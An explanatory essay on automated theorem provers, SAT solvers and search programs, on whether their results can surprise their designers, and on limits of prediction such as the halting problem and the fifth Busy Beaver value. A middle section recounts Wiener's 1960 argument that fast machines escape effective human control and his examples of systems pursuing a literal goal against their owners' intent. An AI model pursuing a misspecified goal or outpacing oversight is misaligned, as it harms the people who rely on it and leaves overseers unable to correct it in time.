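# Predicting, checking and understanding what automated reasoning and search systems conclude

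## What the designer specifies and what the search decides

Automated reasoning is the branch of computer science that builds programs to draw conclusions on their own. The oldest of these programs are automated theorem provers, which search for a proof of a stated claim from stated assumptions. The earliest prover modelled on human methods dates from 1956, according to *A fully automatic problem solver with human-style output* (Ganesalingam and Gowers, 2013). Allen Newell and Herbert Simon studied how they proved theorems themselves, turned their habits into rules, and built the Logic Theory Machine, which proved theorems from Russell and Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*. Search programs are a wider family. They generate candidates, such as chess moves, circuits or computer programs, and keep those that score well on a criterion.

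Whoever builds or uses an automated reasoning or search program specifies what counts as success and which steps the program may take, but not the answer or how to reach it, which they usually could not specify. The result may therefore surprise them. The program may show that a claim they expected to be false is true, reach an expected answer by an odd route, give it a strange form, or satisfy the wording of the task in a way nobody had in mind.

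### Search spaces, success criteria and heuristics

Newell and Simon's *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976) defines stating a problem as supplying a test for solutions and a generator of possible solutions, and solving it as generating something that passes the test. This definition still fits nearly every automated reasoning and search system. They offered it as an answer to the puzzle in Plato's *Meno* of how anyone can look for what they do not know, or recognise it once they have found it. Someone who has a test can recognise an answer they did not know how to produce.

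The search space is the set of all candidates, finished or partial, that the generator can reach. The success criterion is the designer's test for whether a candidate counts as a solution. A heuristic is a rule or learned estimate that decides which candidates the program tries first, without guaranteeing success. Programs need heuristics because search spaces grow so fast. If every position leads to B new ones, there are B^D positions after D steps. With B = 30 and D = 10, that is about 590 trillion.

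The more knowledge of a problem is built into the generator of candidate solutions, the less searching remains. Newell and Simon give the example of solving AX + B = CX + D for X. One program could try numbers for X until one fits. Another could subtract CX and then B from both sides and divide by A − C, reaching the solution without a wrong step. Both programs use the same test for a solution. Most problems worth giving to a machine have enough structure to guide a search but not enough to replace it.

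### Five kinds of system

*Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement* (Suda, 2025) describes a design shared by the most successful theorem provers for first-order logic, the logic of "for every" and "there exists". The prover assumes that the claim is false and rewrites this and its other assumptions as clauses, which are simple statements joined by "or". It then derives consequences until it reaches a contradiction, which is its success criterion. It keeps the clauses in two sets, active and passive. In each round it moves one clause from the passive set to the active set, combines it with the active clauses in every way the rules allow, and adds the conclusions to the passive set. A heuristic selects which clause to move next. Most provers alternate between choosing the oldest clause and the one with the fewest symbols.

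Suda observes that a perfect heuristic would pick only clauses that belong to the proof the prover has yet to find, and that computing it would practically eliminate the search. Real heuristics fall far short of this, and according to *ProofWatch* (2018), a large majority of the clauses that provers select do not help with the proof at hand. Suda trained a neural network on successful runs of the prover Vampire and let it decide the order in which Vampire processed clauses. On problems outside the training set, this change let Vampire solve 20 per cent more under a short time limit than it did with the standard strategy from which the network had first learned.

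A SAT (satisfiability) solver decides whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. *The Science of Brute Force* (Heule and Kullmann, 2017) illustrates how one works with a colouring puzzle. Each of the numbers 1 to 9 must be coloured red or blue so that no sum a + b = c of three different numbers is all one colour. For 1 to 8 this is possible, with 1, 2, 4 and 8 red and the rest blue. For 1 to 9 there are 512 colourings, and a naive program would try them all. A solver can instead make 1 and 3 blue and follow the consequences. Now 2 and 4 must be red, because 1 + 2 = 3 and 1 + 3 = 4. So 6 must be blue, which makes 7 and 9 red, but then 2, 7 and 9 are all red and 2 + 7 = 9. This dead end rules out all 128 colourings in which 1 and 3 are blue. Six dead ends of this sort cover all 512 colourings, so no valid colouring exists.

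*Boolean Satisfiability via Imitation Learning* (2025) outlines the dominant design, in which the solver also records a new clause at each dead end, to avoid repeating the mistake, and jumps back to an earlier choice. The heuristic picks the next variable to set. Heule and Kullmann estimate that, for the largest problem they discuss, a specially tuned heuristic cut the number of cases at least a hundredfold compared with the alternatives.

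Chess programs have an exact success criterion, checkmate, but in most positions it is too many moves ahead for their search to reach. Newell and Simon point out that a program can generate legal moves but has no way to generate only winning ones. It therefore searches a tree of moves and replies to a limited depth, scores the positions there with an approximate measure, and plays the move that leads to the best score if the opponent replies well. In 1976 such trees could run to a million branches, while grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred. Because the scores are estimates, a move that the program rates highly may still lose.

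Evolutionary search is modeled on breeding. The designer chooses a way of writing candidates down (a circuit, say, as a list of components and connections), a procedure that randomly alters candidates or splices two together, and a score, called fitness. The program scores a random starting population, replaces the worst members with altered copies of the best, and repeats this over many generations. The score both defines success and steers the search, because high-scoring candidates get copied. The procedure need not reflect how an engineer would design a circuit.

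In the newest arrangement, the generator is a language model, a neural network that has learned to continue text. It writes a proof or a program, a second program tests it, and the system keeps what passes. For computer programs, the test may be a list of inputs with known outputs. For proofs, it is often a proof assistant such as Lean, software in which people write definitions, claims and proofs so that a computer can check every step. Asterisk's *Automating Math* likens it to a programming language for proofs. A small component, the kernel, alone determines whether a proof is accepted, so fluency does not help a faulty argument pass. Science News' *The Proof in the Code traces efforts to digitally verify mathematical truths* reports that AI researchers also used Lean's library of mathematics to train models such as AlphaProof.

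### A small theorem, by hand and by machine

A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into a third. The operation is associative, so brackets do not matter. One element, e, leaves every other unchanged, and every element x has an inverse x⁻¹ that combines with it to give e. In some groups, x·x = e for every x. Flipping light switches is an example, since flipping the same set of switches twice restores the starting state. A textbook exercise is to prove that the order of combination never matters in such a group, so x·y = y·x for all x and y.

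By hand it takes a few lines. The product xy is itself an element of the group, so

(xy)(xy) = e.

Multiply both sides by x on the left. The two x's at the front cancel, because xx = e, and this leaves

yxy = x.

Multiply both sides by y on the right. The two y's at the end cancel, and

yx = xy.

Kovács and Voronkov, in *First-Order Theorem Proving and VAMPIRE* (2013), gave this exercise to Vampire. Their input was five formulas: three group axioms, the assumption that x·x = e, and the claim. It contained no hint to look at (xy)(xy). The program ignores the names users give the formulas, and it needs no concept of a group.

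Vampire began by negating the claim, which gave it two particular elements a and b with ab ≠ ba. It then combined equations to derive x(xy) = y, which cancels a repeated element, and x⁻¹(xy) = y, which cancels an element with its inverse. It also derived x(y(xy)) = e, the starting point of the proof by hand. It used the equation x⁻¹e = x to reach y(xy) = x, the halfway point of the hand proof above. From there it derived xy = yx by cancelling on the left, where the hand proof cancels on the right. This contradicts ab ≠ ba, and the search stopped after 0.007 seconds.

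The run generated 203 formulas, and 26 of them appear in the proof. The axioms have infinitely many other consequences, such as e⁻¹ = e or x(y(yx)) = e, that are true but don't help here, and a prover can't determine in advance which of its equations will matter. Kovács and Voronkov warn that applying every rule blindly makes the search space grow very quickly. Much of Vampire's machinery therefore deletes or simplifies newly derived formulas.

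A later lecture, Kovács and Voronkov's *First-Order Theorem Proving, TPTP, and Vampire*, gives a different proof for the same exercise. The input states that e·x = x but not that x·e = x, which the proof by hand used without comment. The printed proof derives x·e = x from the assumption and never uses the axiom about inverses. The 2013 proof did use that axiom, but no one had asked for it to be used then or left out in the later proof.

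The route a search takes can change for even smaller reasons. Vampire adjusts its search to the time limit, and Kovács and Voronkov have seen it find proofs under a limit of less than 5 per cent of the time it needs with no limit. Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues note in *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (2023) that when several SAT solvers race on the same formula, they may return different proofs from one run to the next. A patient person could still follow every step of a single exercise, but *Experimental Results for Vampire on the Equational Theories Project* (2025) describes a trial with 22,028,942 questions about whether one equation implies another.

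### Result, route and reason

The result in the group example is that xy = yx. A route is a sequence of steps that leads to the result, and we now have three routes. The reason, which is distinct from both, is that inverting a product in any group reverses its order, so (xy)⁻¹ = y⁻¹x⁻¹, much as someone who puts on socks and then shoes has to take off the shoes first. If x·x = e for every x, then every element is its own inverse. Inverting xy therefore leaves it unchanged, but it also gives yx, so xy = yx.

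Someone who knows the reason can also see what the theorem depends on. If the assumption were x·x·x = e instead, x would not generally be its own inverse, so the argument would fail. There are groups of this kind in which xy and yx differ. Every line of Vampire's two proofs is correct, but none singles out this point, and the later proof does not mention inverses.

Ganesalingam and Gowers similarly distinguish solutions that are mere "certificates of truth" from arguments of the kind a good mathematician might produce. They attribute the difference to a choice that designers made. Early provers imitated people. Then, in the 1960s, J. A. Robinson introduced resolution, a single rule of inference that didn't correspond to anything people do. It was far more effective than anything before it, and most of the field adopted it, but its proofs were often difficult or impossible for people to follow.

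Designers can regain some control over how a prover reaches a proof. Ganesalingam and Gowers built a prover that uses only moves they recognised from their own practice and writes up its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. Alan Bundy, whom they quote, built provers that follow plans abstracted from human proofs, and he treated an "accidental" proof as a fault in the plan. The human-like approach had a drawback, at least at that stage, because existing provers could already solve every problem that Ganesalingam and Gowers's 2013 program solved. They expected the approach to bring benefits later.

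### Four questions about an output

We can ask whether anyone could have predicted a system's conclusion, whether anyone can check it, whether it is what people meant to ask for, and whether anyone understands why it holds. For the group theorem, the answer to all four questions is yes, as long as the first is about the result and not the steps the search took to reach it. In other cases, the answers differ from one question to another.

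In the 1930s Herbert Robbins conjectured that three short equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". People tried to prove it for six decades before William McCune's prover EQP succeeded in 1996, after running for eight days. According to Beeson's *The Mechanization of Mathematics*, nobody noticed that it had finished until a day later. Robbins had predicted the result but not the proof, which was fifteen lines long and easy for people to check. Beeson stresses that they could check it without attaching any meaning to the symbols, so checking the proof doesn't show how much a reader understands it.

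Whether a proof answers the intended question can depend on a single character. In the input file that Kovács and Voronkov print for the group exercise, the claim begins "for every X" but uses both X and Y. The omission is harmless because Vampire treats an unquantified variable as "for every". If the convention were "for some", the claim would be only that some element commutes with all the others. This is true in every group, because e always does, so Vampire could have returned a correct proof of this trivial claim instead of the intended one.

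Three whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if a² + b² = c². Heule and Kullmann report that the numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be split into two parts so that neither contains such a triple, and that adding 7,825 makes this impossible. Nobody could know before the run whether the solver would succeed. Its proof takes up 200 terabytes, which a computer can check but no person could read. Quanta Magazine's *To Have Machines Make Math Proofs, Turn Them Into a Puzzle* (2025) reports that critics have called such proofs "disgusting". We lack an understanding of why the limit falls at 7,825. The blog post *How Hard Really Is SAT* (2016) looked for something special about the number and listed the seven triples in which it is the largest member, but found nothing to explain the limit.

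## Can a program's conclusion surprise the person who wrote it?

If one old argument about machines were sound, programmers could predict everything their programs conclude. The argument has two premises:

1. A program's output follows from the program and its input.
2. The programmer knows the program and the input.

One argument is that a machine puts out only what its programmer put in, so its output should not surprise the programmer.

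The first premise is older than electronic computers. In a 1908 passage that Beeson quotes, the mathematician Henri Poincaré imagined a machine that turns axioms into theorems, much as a legendary machine in Chicago turned live pigs into hams and sausages. Burck (1964), in *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, told *Fortune* readers that a computer's conclusions are "the logical consequences of the data and program fed into it". This is true unless the hardware fails, even for programs that use random numbers, if we count those numbers as input.

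The second premise holds less often. Large programs have many authors, and few people read all the data they feed in. But the argument fails even when one person has written every line and chosen every input.

### Lovelace's note and Turing's answer

Ada Lovelace usually gets credit for the argument. In 1843 she published a translation of an article on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built, and added long notes of her own. In Note G, which *Ada Lovelace* (2012) reproduces, she warned against exaggerating the Engine's powers. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

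Lovelace's claim is narrower than the later argument. She said that someone has to tell the Engine how to proceed, but she did not say that this person must know what it will print. The same note sets out how the Engine could calculate the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that appears in many formulas. She told Babbage in a letter that she wanted an example of something the Engine could work out "without having been worked out by human head & hands first". Note A of her *Notes by the Translator* suggests that the Engine might compose elaborate music, if someone could express the rules of harmony in a form it could use.

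Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, answered several versions of Lovelace's objection. One version claims that a machine can never do anything really new. He replied that nobody can be certain their own original work did not grow from what a teacher taught them, or from following well-known general principles. He preferred the version that a machine can never take us by surprise, because experience could test it directly. He reported that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had calculated what to expect in a hurry or not at all. A critic might say that the surprise came from a creative act in his own mind, so the machine deserved no credit. Turing answered that the same would be true if a person or a book had surprised him.

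He then identified the mistake behind the objection. Philosophers and mathematicians tend to assume that as soon as a mind knows a fact, it also knows all the fact's consequences. He granted that this assumption is often useful, but said that it is false and that people who forget this go on to suppose there is no merit in merely working out consequences.

### The missing assumption

We can write K(A) for "the programmer knows A". Let P be a complete description of a program and its input, and let O be a statement of its output. The two premises then come to

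P entails O, and K(P).

To conclude K(O), we need another rule: if K(A), and A entails B, then K(B). Logicians call this idealisation logical omniscience, because anyone whose knowledge obeyed it would know everything that follows from anything they know.

Nobody knows everything that follows from what they know. The rules of checkers fit on a page, and they determine how the game ends if both sides play perfectly. People knew the rules for centuries without knowing that result. In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues announced that it is a draw, after a project that began in 1989 and at times used many computers.

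In principle, a programmer could use pencil and paper to work out the output of any run that ends. But that means running the program by hand, and a person who learns the output by running the program has not predicted it. Whether there is a quicker way depends on the program, and Turing proved that for some questions about programs no general method exists.

The argument that a program can't surprise its programmer, because the programmer put in whatever comes out, uses "put in" in two senses. The programmer put the draw into a checkers program in the sense that they typed in the rules, which determine the result. But in another sense, people put in only what they know or intend. The premise establishes only that the rules determined the output, which doesn't show that the programmer knew what it would be. The same reasoning would imply that no theorem ever tells mathematicians anything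 new, since their axioms already entail it.

Turing's surprises are modest evidence, because many would have disappeared if he had calculated more carefully. The harder cases are those in which the calculation is too long for anyone to do. Even then, a surprise shows that the programmer couldn't foresee the result, not that the machine is creative or wants anything. Much of the quarrel that began in 1960 came from treating surprise, creativity and desire as one issue.

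### Wiener on understanding that comes too late

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), argued that machines "transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and that this can make them both effective and dangerous. He gave the argument as a lecture in Chicago in December 1959 and published it in *Science* the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He rejected the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody has put into it. He also rejected the idea, which people often drew from this belief, that a machine must stay subject to its makers, who can step in and change its policy whenever they like.

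Wiener conceded that people may eventually be able to understand the behaviour of any machine they can build. But he argued that this might take them as long as the machine took to do its work, or even years or generations. A machine no more intelligent than its makers may still work much faster than they do, and it may finish its task long before they understand how. By then, any criticism they have is useless. Wiener compared them to a driver whose car hits a wall before they can react to seeing it. To prevent a disaster, he argued, people's understanding has to develop at the same pace as the machine's performance.

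Turing answered the old argument by denying that people know all the consequences of what they know. Wiener was willing to suppose that they would eventually work out the relevant ones, but asked whether they would do so in time to act.

Wiener's main example was game-playing programs. The simplest kind scores each possible move with fixed weights for such things as pieces gained and mobility, and opponents find its play rigid. A learning program also reviews the record between games and looks for the weights that best match the games won as opposed to those lost or drawn. Tricks that used to beat it may then stop working. Wiener wrote that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such checkers programs could clearly outplay their programmers. They were still clumsy in the endgame because most used the same strategy throughout, although the task changes once few pieces remain.

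He described their tactics as possibly "quite unforeseen" and found originality even in how they weighted the features of a position. From this he concluded that they had escaped their makers' "completely effective control". More generally, he argued that automation takes away the designer's and the operator's "effective understanding of many of the stages" by which a machine reaches its conclusions. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who can't stand up because he gets no signals about where his limbs are. An operator can likewise have a working off switch but not enough information to know when to press it.

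The checkers example supports Wiener's claim about foresight better than his claim about control. A programmer who is losing to a program can stop the game at any moment, and nothing outside the game depends on the result. Wiener needed a further condition to get from an unforeseen move to a loss of control, and he stated it later in the article. The machine's action must be so fast and irrevocable that people don't have the information to intervene before it is complete. The checkers program didn't meet this condition, and whether another machine does depends on what it is connected to.

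### What Samuel defended

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the best-known learning checkers program, replied to Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* prints extracts in which he writes that a machine is not a genie, that it doesn't work by magic and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", except when it occasionally malfunctions. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes the line with Samuel's jab "Wiener to the contrary" included.

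Samuel argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are either the programmer's, "as specified in advance", or subsidiary ones that the machine derives from these by the programmer's rules. He allowed that a program might also change the rules by which it derives them, but only after someone had instructed it how to proceed. He thought that anyone who believed otherwise must either believe in magic or regard the human will as an illusion.

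This is a persuasive account of where a checkers program's goals come from. Samuel wrote his program to play to win. When it played for control of the centre of the board, that was because its procedure had found that controlling the centre went with winning. We can explain every move it made without assuming it had goals of its own.

But saying that the subsidiary aims are "derived" from Samuel's instructions doesn't settle whether he could foresee them. He specified the rules of derivation, but he would have had to carry out the derivations to know what they produced. Knowing every subsidiary aim just because it follows from his instructions would again require logical omniscience. Wiener's argument about time required only that the machine be faster than people, not that it work by magic or have a will.

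In an earlier paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel reported that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of playing time, to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program. He had given it the rules, a sense of direction and a list of features that might matter. He had not told it how much weight each feature deserved, or even whether the feature was an advantage or a drawback, because he did not know.

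Samuel held to his view of Wiener for the rest of his career. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Nearly two decades later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) commented on one of Wiener's papers from the early 1950s. He thought the paper level-headed, but described Wiener's later concern with the dangers of automation as "almost paranoid" and his fears as largely unjustified. In another draft, prepared for the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) endorsed Wiener's early statement that the dangers of the machine come from our own "stupidities and shortcomings" and not from an independent will. He wrote that this conclusion was still valid even though computers had become far more complex. He complained that Wiener's followers were blaming the computer for human failings.

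Wiener and Samuel disagreed less on this point than their tone suggests. Wiener wrote in 1960 that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", and he compared intelligent machines to clever Greek slaves who dominated their Roman masters. Samuel's reply is a fair answer to that passage. But the harm in Wiener's practical examples comes from people who start a fast process with a badly chosen goal. That is also a human mistake, and people are more likely to make it if they believe they always know what their machines will do.

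### Three early programs

Samuel's checkers program shows how little a programmer needs to know about how the program will play. It looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions by adding up features, each multiplied by a weight. Samuel supplied 38 features, of which the program used 16 at a time. In one training method, two versions, Alpha and Beta, played each other. Alpha adjusted its weights during play to bring its score for a position closer to the score it got by looking further ahead. It also replaced features that seemed unimportant with others from the 38. Beta kept its scoring fixed during each game, but took over Alpha's scoring for the next game if Alpha won.

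Samuel designed all of this, and he could have explained any single adjustment. But to know the weights after ten hours, he would have had to follow the adjustments through every game, and each game depended on the adjustments made in earlier games. He hoped the program would improve and had designed it to do so, but he could not have written down beforehand the weights that made it better or the moves they would lead to.

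Newell and Simon wrote the Logic Theory Machine, usually called the Logic Theorist, with the programmer Cliff Shaw. It is the standard early example from mathematics. It worked backwards from the theorem it had to prove, looking for axioms or earlier theorems that led to it by substitution or a simple inference. Early in 1956, before the program ran on a computer, Simon gave cards describing its parts to his wife, his children and some students, who carried it out by hand.

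The program later found a proof of theorem 2.85 of *Principia Mathematica* that was shorter than Whitehead and Russell's. The theorem is that if "p or q" implies "p or r", then either p is true or q implies r. If p is true, the conclusion holds. If p is false, "p or q" amounts to q and "p or r" amounts to r, so the assumption becomes "q implies r". Simon wrote to Russell about the proof, and Russell was delighted.

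The theorem had been in print since 1910, so only the proof was new. Whitehead and Russell were trying to derive mathematics from logic and had no particular reason to look for the shortest proof of each small theorem. The case is therefore weak evidence of mathematical talent in a program. But Newell, Shaw and Simon knew the method in every detail and still learned of the shorter proof from the program's output, which is good evidence that programmers don't always know what their programs will produce.

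The last example is a famous proof that many accounts credit to the wrong source. Herbert Gelernter's geometry program, which ran at IBM in 1959, proved theorems of school geometry. One theorem in this field is that if two sides of a triangle are equal, the angles opposite them are equal too. Textbooks often prove it by drawing a line from the top of the triangle to the middle of the base and comparing the two halves. A neater proof needs no extra line. It compares the triangle ABC, where AB = AC, with itself read in the other order, ACB. AB equals AC, AC equals AB, and both triangles share the angle A between those sides. The triangles are therefore congruent, so the angle at B equals the angle at C.

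Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, told Jeremy Bernstein of *The New Yorker* in 1981 that he had found this proof himself, by working through on paper what a geometry program might do. He did this in 1956, before Gelernter's program existed, and didn't know at the time that Pappus of Alexandria had given the same proof in the fourth century. The popular story that Gelernter's program astonished its author with the proof doesn't match Minsky's account.

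The corrected story is better evidence against the old argument than the legend is. Minsky wrote the rules, followed them himself, and reached a proof he had not expected. No machine was involved, so a machine's will or originality cannot explain the surprise. It came entirely from consequences of simple rules that he had not yet worked out. The proof surprised him only because he did not already know it, and a reader of Pappus would have recognised it at once.

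### Four kinds of surprise

An unexpected truth is a conclusion that nobody knew to be correct. In 1956, Simon predicted that computers would prove new mathematical theorems within ten years. In 1966, as Beeson recounts, a user guiding the interactive prover SAM towards a proof of a known theorem noticed that an equation SAM had derived led directly to the answer to a related open question. This is widely regarded as the first new mathematical result found with the help of an automated theorem prover. SAM had no way to detect that the equation was important, so the answer would have gone unnoticed without an attentive user.

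A program can take an unexpected route to a conclusion that people already know or believe. The Logic Theorist's proof of theorem 2.85 and EQP's proof of the Robbins conjecture are examples. Beeson quotes *The New York Times* as reporting that people would have called EQP's proof creative if a human had thought of it.

Some programs must produce an object, such as a circuit, a colouring or a set of weights, and the object can be unlike anything the designer imagined. Samuel expected his program to find useful weights and could test them by playing against it, but he had no particular weights in mind. An unexpected object may be easy to test but hard to explain, because winning games with a set of weights doesn't show why those weights work.

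Finally, a program can satisfy the task as written and still produce a result its designer did not want. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt with a stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. He also imagined a machine trained on a war game, which could win on points at the cost of national survival if the rules for victory did not match what the country wanted. He had made the same point more than a decade earlier in an unpublished 1949 essay, quoted by Freethink, which predicted that machines would do what we ask and not what we ought to ask.

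A program can interpret its task in a surprising way without a long calculation. The factory owner could have foreseen the bottles by thinking about the instruction for a minute. The example also exposes a gap in Samuel's strongest claim, that the machine's intentions are those of the programmer "as specified in advance". The owner intended to make money but specified as many bottles as possible, so he doesn't get what he intended, even though nothing in the factory has a will of its own.

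## What can be known before the search has finished

People who start a search often want to know in advance whether it will succeed, how long it will take and what it will find. To predict this without running the program, they need a shortcut. Mathematicians have proved that no shortcut works for every program, but they have found shortcuts for many particular programs.

### The halting theorem and Rice's theorem

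The halting theorem goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936. No program can determine in finitely many steps, for every program P and every input x, whether P eventually stops when run on x.

To see why, suppose that a program H could do this. We could then write a program D that takes the text of a program p as its input and uses H to determine whether p stops when it runs on its own text. D loops forever if H outputs "stops", and it stops if H outputs "runs forever". When D runs on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about D.

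Henry Gordon Rice extended this result in 1953 to properties of the function a program computes, meaning the output, if any, that it gives for each input. Examples are "outputs 7 on input 0" and "sorts every list correctly". If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has it. Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its length, or every property of its running time. For example, running a program for a thousand steps shows whether it stops within that limit.

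Both theorems rule out a single method that is right about all programs, but they allow correct predictions about a given program, as well as methods that handle a large class of programs and answer "unknown" for the rest. Many search programs have a time limit, so we know that they will stop. If we can't foresee such a program's answer, the obstacle is the amount of computation needed to work it out, not the halting theorem.

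### Proofs of unbounded length

A theory is undecidable if no program can determine, for every sentence, whether it is a theorem. First-order logic, in which Vampire works, is undecidable, and so is Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. A program can still check any given proof in these theories, so it can search for a proof by trying candidates. Knowing how long the shortest proof might be would help with this search.

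Suppose there were a computable function f such that every theorem of n symbols had a proof of at most f(n) symbols. We could then decide whether any sentence of n symbols is a theorem:

1. Compute f(n).
2. List every string of at most f(n) symbols. There are finitely many.
3. Check whether any of them is a proof of the sentence.
4. If one is, the sentence is a theorem. If none is, it is not, because a theorem would have had a proof on the list.

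In an undecidable theory, no computable function of a theorem's length bounds the length of its shortest proof. If one did, we could decide whether any statement is a theorem by checking every possible proof up to that bound. So for some n, there is a theorem of n symbols with no proof shorter than 2ⁿ symbols, and the same holds if we replace 2ⁿ with any other computable function.

For each n, some number still bounds these proofs, because only finitely many theorems have n symbols. But no program can compute that number for every n. So a user whose prover has run for a week can't, in general, calculate how long it must run before the lack of a proof would show that none exists. McCune couldn't have used a general formula based on the length of the problem to decide when it was safe to give up on the Robbins conjecture. This doesn't mean that proofs are usually long. Vampire solved the group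 exercise almost at once, and experience with similar problems may support a good estimate, though not a guarantee.

The length of a proof also depends on the axioms. Kurt Gödel showed in 1936 that a stronger system can drastically shorten proofs of theorems that a weaker system can already prove. Consider the sentence "This statement cannot be proved in Peano arithmetic in fewer than a googolplex symbols", where a googolplex is 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰. If the sentence had a proof that short, it would be false, and checking that proof would give a disproof in Peano arithmetic, making Peano arithmetic inconsistent. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, the sentence has no proof that short and is therefore true.

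Peano arithmetic can also prove the sentence by checking that no string of fewer than a googolplex symbols is a proof of it, but this proof has at least a googolplex symbols itself. Ours took a few lines because we assumed that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which it can't prove about itself. If we add this assumption as an axiom, then for any computable function f, some theorem of Peano arithmetic has a proof of n symbols with the axiom but no proof shorter than f(n) without it. If a prover has found nothing after a week, adding an axiom may therefore help more than running it for another week.

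### The fifth Busy Beaver number

The Busy Beaver problem, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, shows how far people can get with individual programs when no general method exists. It concerns Turing machines that work on an endless tape of cells, each holding 0 or 1. At each step, a machine reads one cell. A table of rules then determines, from that symbol and the machine's current state, what to write, whether to move left or right, and which state to enter. S(n) is the largest number of steps that any machine with n states takes when started on a tape of zeros, counting only machines that eventually halt.

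No program can compute S(n) for every n. If one could, we could decide whether any n-state machine halts. We would run it for S(n) steps, and if it was still running after that, it would never halt. But people can still try to prove the value of S(n) for a particular n. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. To show that this is S(5), someone had to prove that every other five-state machine either halts within that many steps or never halts.

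*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how an online group, most of whose members had no academic post, finished this proof in 2024. There are about 16.7 trillion possible tables for five states. The group built each table rule by rule, adding a rule only when the machine reached a situation that its table did not yet cover. This avoided tables that differ only in unused rules or in the names of the states, and left 181,385,789 machines. Nobody could be certain of that number beforehand, because whether a table is extended depends on whether its machine halts.

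The group then applied a series of programs, each of which returns "halts", "does not halt" or "unknown" for a given machine. The machines these programs settled fall into the following groups.

| Method | Machines settled |
|---|---|
| Short simulation and detection of loops | 175,373,810 |
| Tracking which short stretches of tape can occur | 6,005,142 |
| Tracking repeated blocks of symbols | 6,577 |
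| Descriptions of the tape by finite automata, some with weights | 40 |
| Reduction to a machine with a known proof | 24 |
| Simulation for up to 47,176,870 steps | 183 |
| Individual proofs | 13 |

One way to prove that a machine never halts is to show that it is in a loop. A looping machine either returns to exactly the same configuration (its state, its position and the contents of the tape) or keeps repeating a pattern that moves along the tape. Most other proofs describe a set of configurations that includes the starting one but no halting one, and show that no step leads out of the set. The set can be much larger than the set of configurations the machine visits. Such a proof establishes that the machine will never halt, though not where it will be after a million steps. Simulation alone can't establish that a machine will never halt, because a machine that is still running might stop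 later.

The general methods all failed on thirteen machines. Georgi Georgiev, a Bulgarian programmer known online as Skelet, had identified all of them in 2003. One eventually repeats a moving pattern, but only after about 5.42 × 10⁵¹ steps. Another runs two counters that use Fibonacci numbers, and it would halt if the counters ever got out of sync. The last machine to be settled, Skelet #17, transforms a list of numbers by complicated rules, and the formal proof that it never halts is nearly 7,000 lines long. The group wrote the whole argument in the proof assistant Coq, which can check it in about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores.

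Experts have been poor at predicting what people would manage to prove. In 1963 Radó called the situation for S(4) "entirely hopeless at present". Twenty years later, Allen Brady published a proof that S(4) = 107. In 1990 Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove that S(5) is 47,176,870, but this has since been proved.

The group has already found a six-state machine, which they call Antihydra, that looks much harder. Its behaviour depends on a sequence that starts with 8, in which each number is one and a half times the previous one, rounded down: 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. The machine halts if the sequence has ever produced more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Nobody knows how to prove that this never happens.

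Whether some larger machines halt depends on famous questions in mathematics. One with 25 states halts only if some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes, which would disprove Goldbach's conjecture. Another, with 748 states, searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard system of axioms for set theory. If ZF is consistent, the value of S(748) cannot be proved from its axioms.

### Irreducible processes and their coarse features

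Even when we know that a program will stop, there may be no quicker way to learn its result than to run it. Stephen Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility. A program that adds up the numbers from 1 to n is reducible, because it performs about n additions while the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the same result in three operations. Working out the state of an irreducible process after n steps takes roughly as much computation as running those steps.

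Wolfram's best-known examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of black and white cells that all update together, each by a rule that depends only on its own colour and the colours of its two neighbours. Under rule 110, a white cell turns black if the cell to its right is black, and a black cell turns white if both its neighbours are black. All other cells stay the same. With a suitable starting row, rule 110 can carry out any computation, so a general method for predicting its long-run behaviour would solve the halting problem.

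Wolfram suggested that irreducibility explains why complex natural systems seem so hard to model. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, objected that in practice people want only coarse information. They grouped the cells of an automaton into blocks, replaced each block with a single cell, and looked for a new rule that would govern these cells. The new rule is acceptable if two procedures always give the same picture:

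1. Run the original rule for a fixed number of steps, then replace the blocks.
2. Replace the blocks first, then apply the new rule once.

Rules of this sort have been found for automata in all four of Wolfram's classes, including at least one automaton that is irreducible and capable of any computation. According to *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008), rule 110 becomes a much simpler, predictable system when treated this way.

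The objection succeeds only if the coarse description preserves what we want to know. If we replaced every block with a white cell, we could predict the result perfectly but would learn nothing about the original system. The Busy Beaver proofs worked because a coarse description of the tape was enough to rule out halting. For Antihydra, nobody has found a description that is both simple enough to analyze and detailed enough to determine whether it halts.

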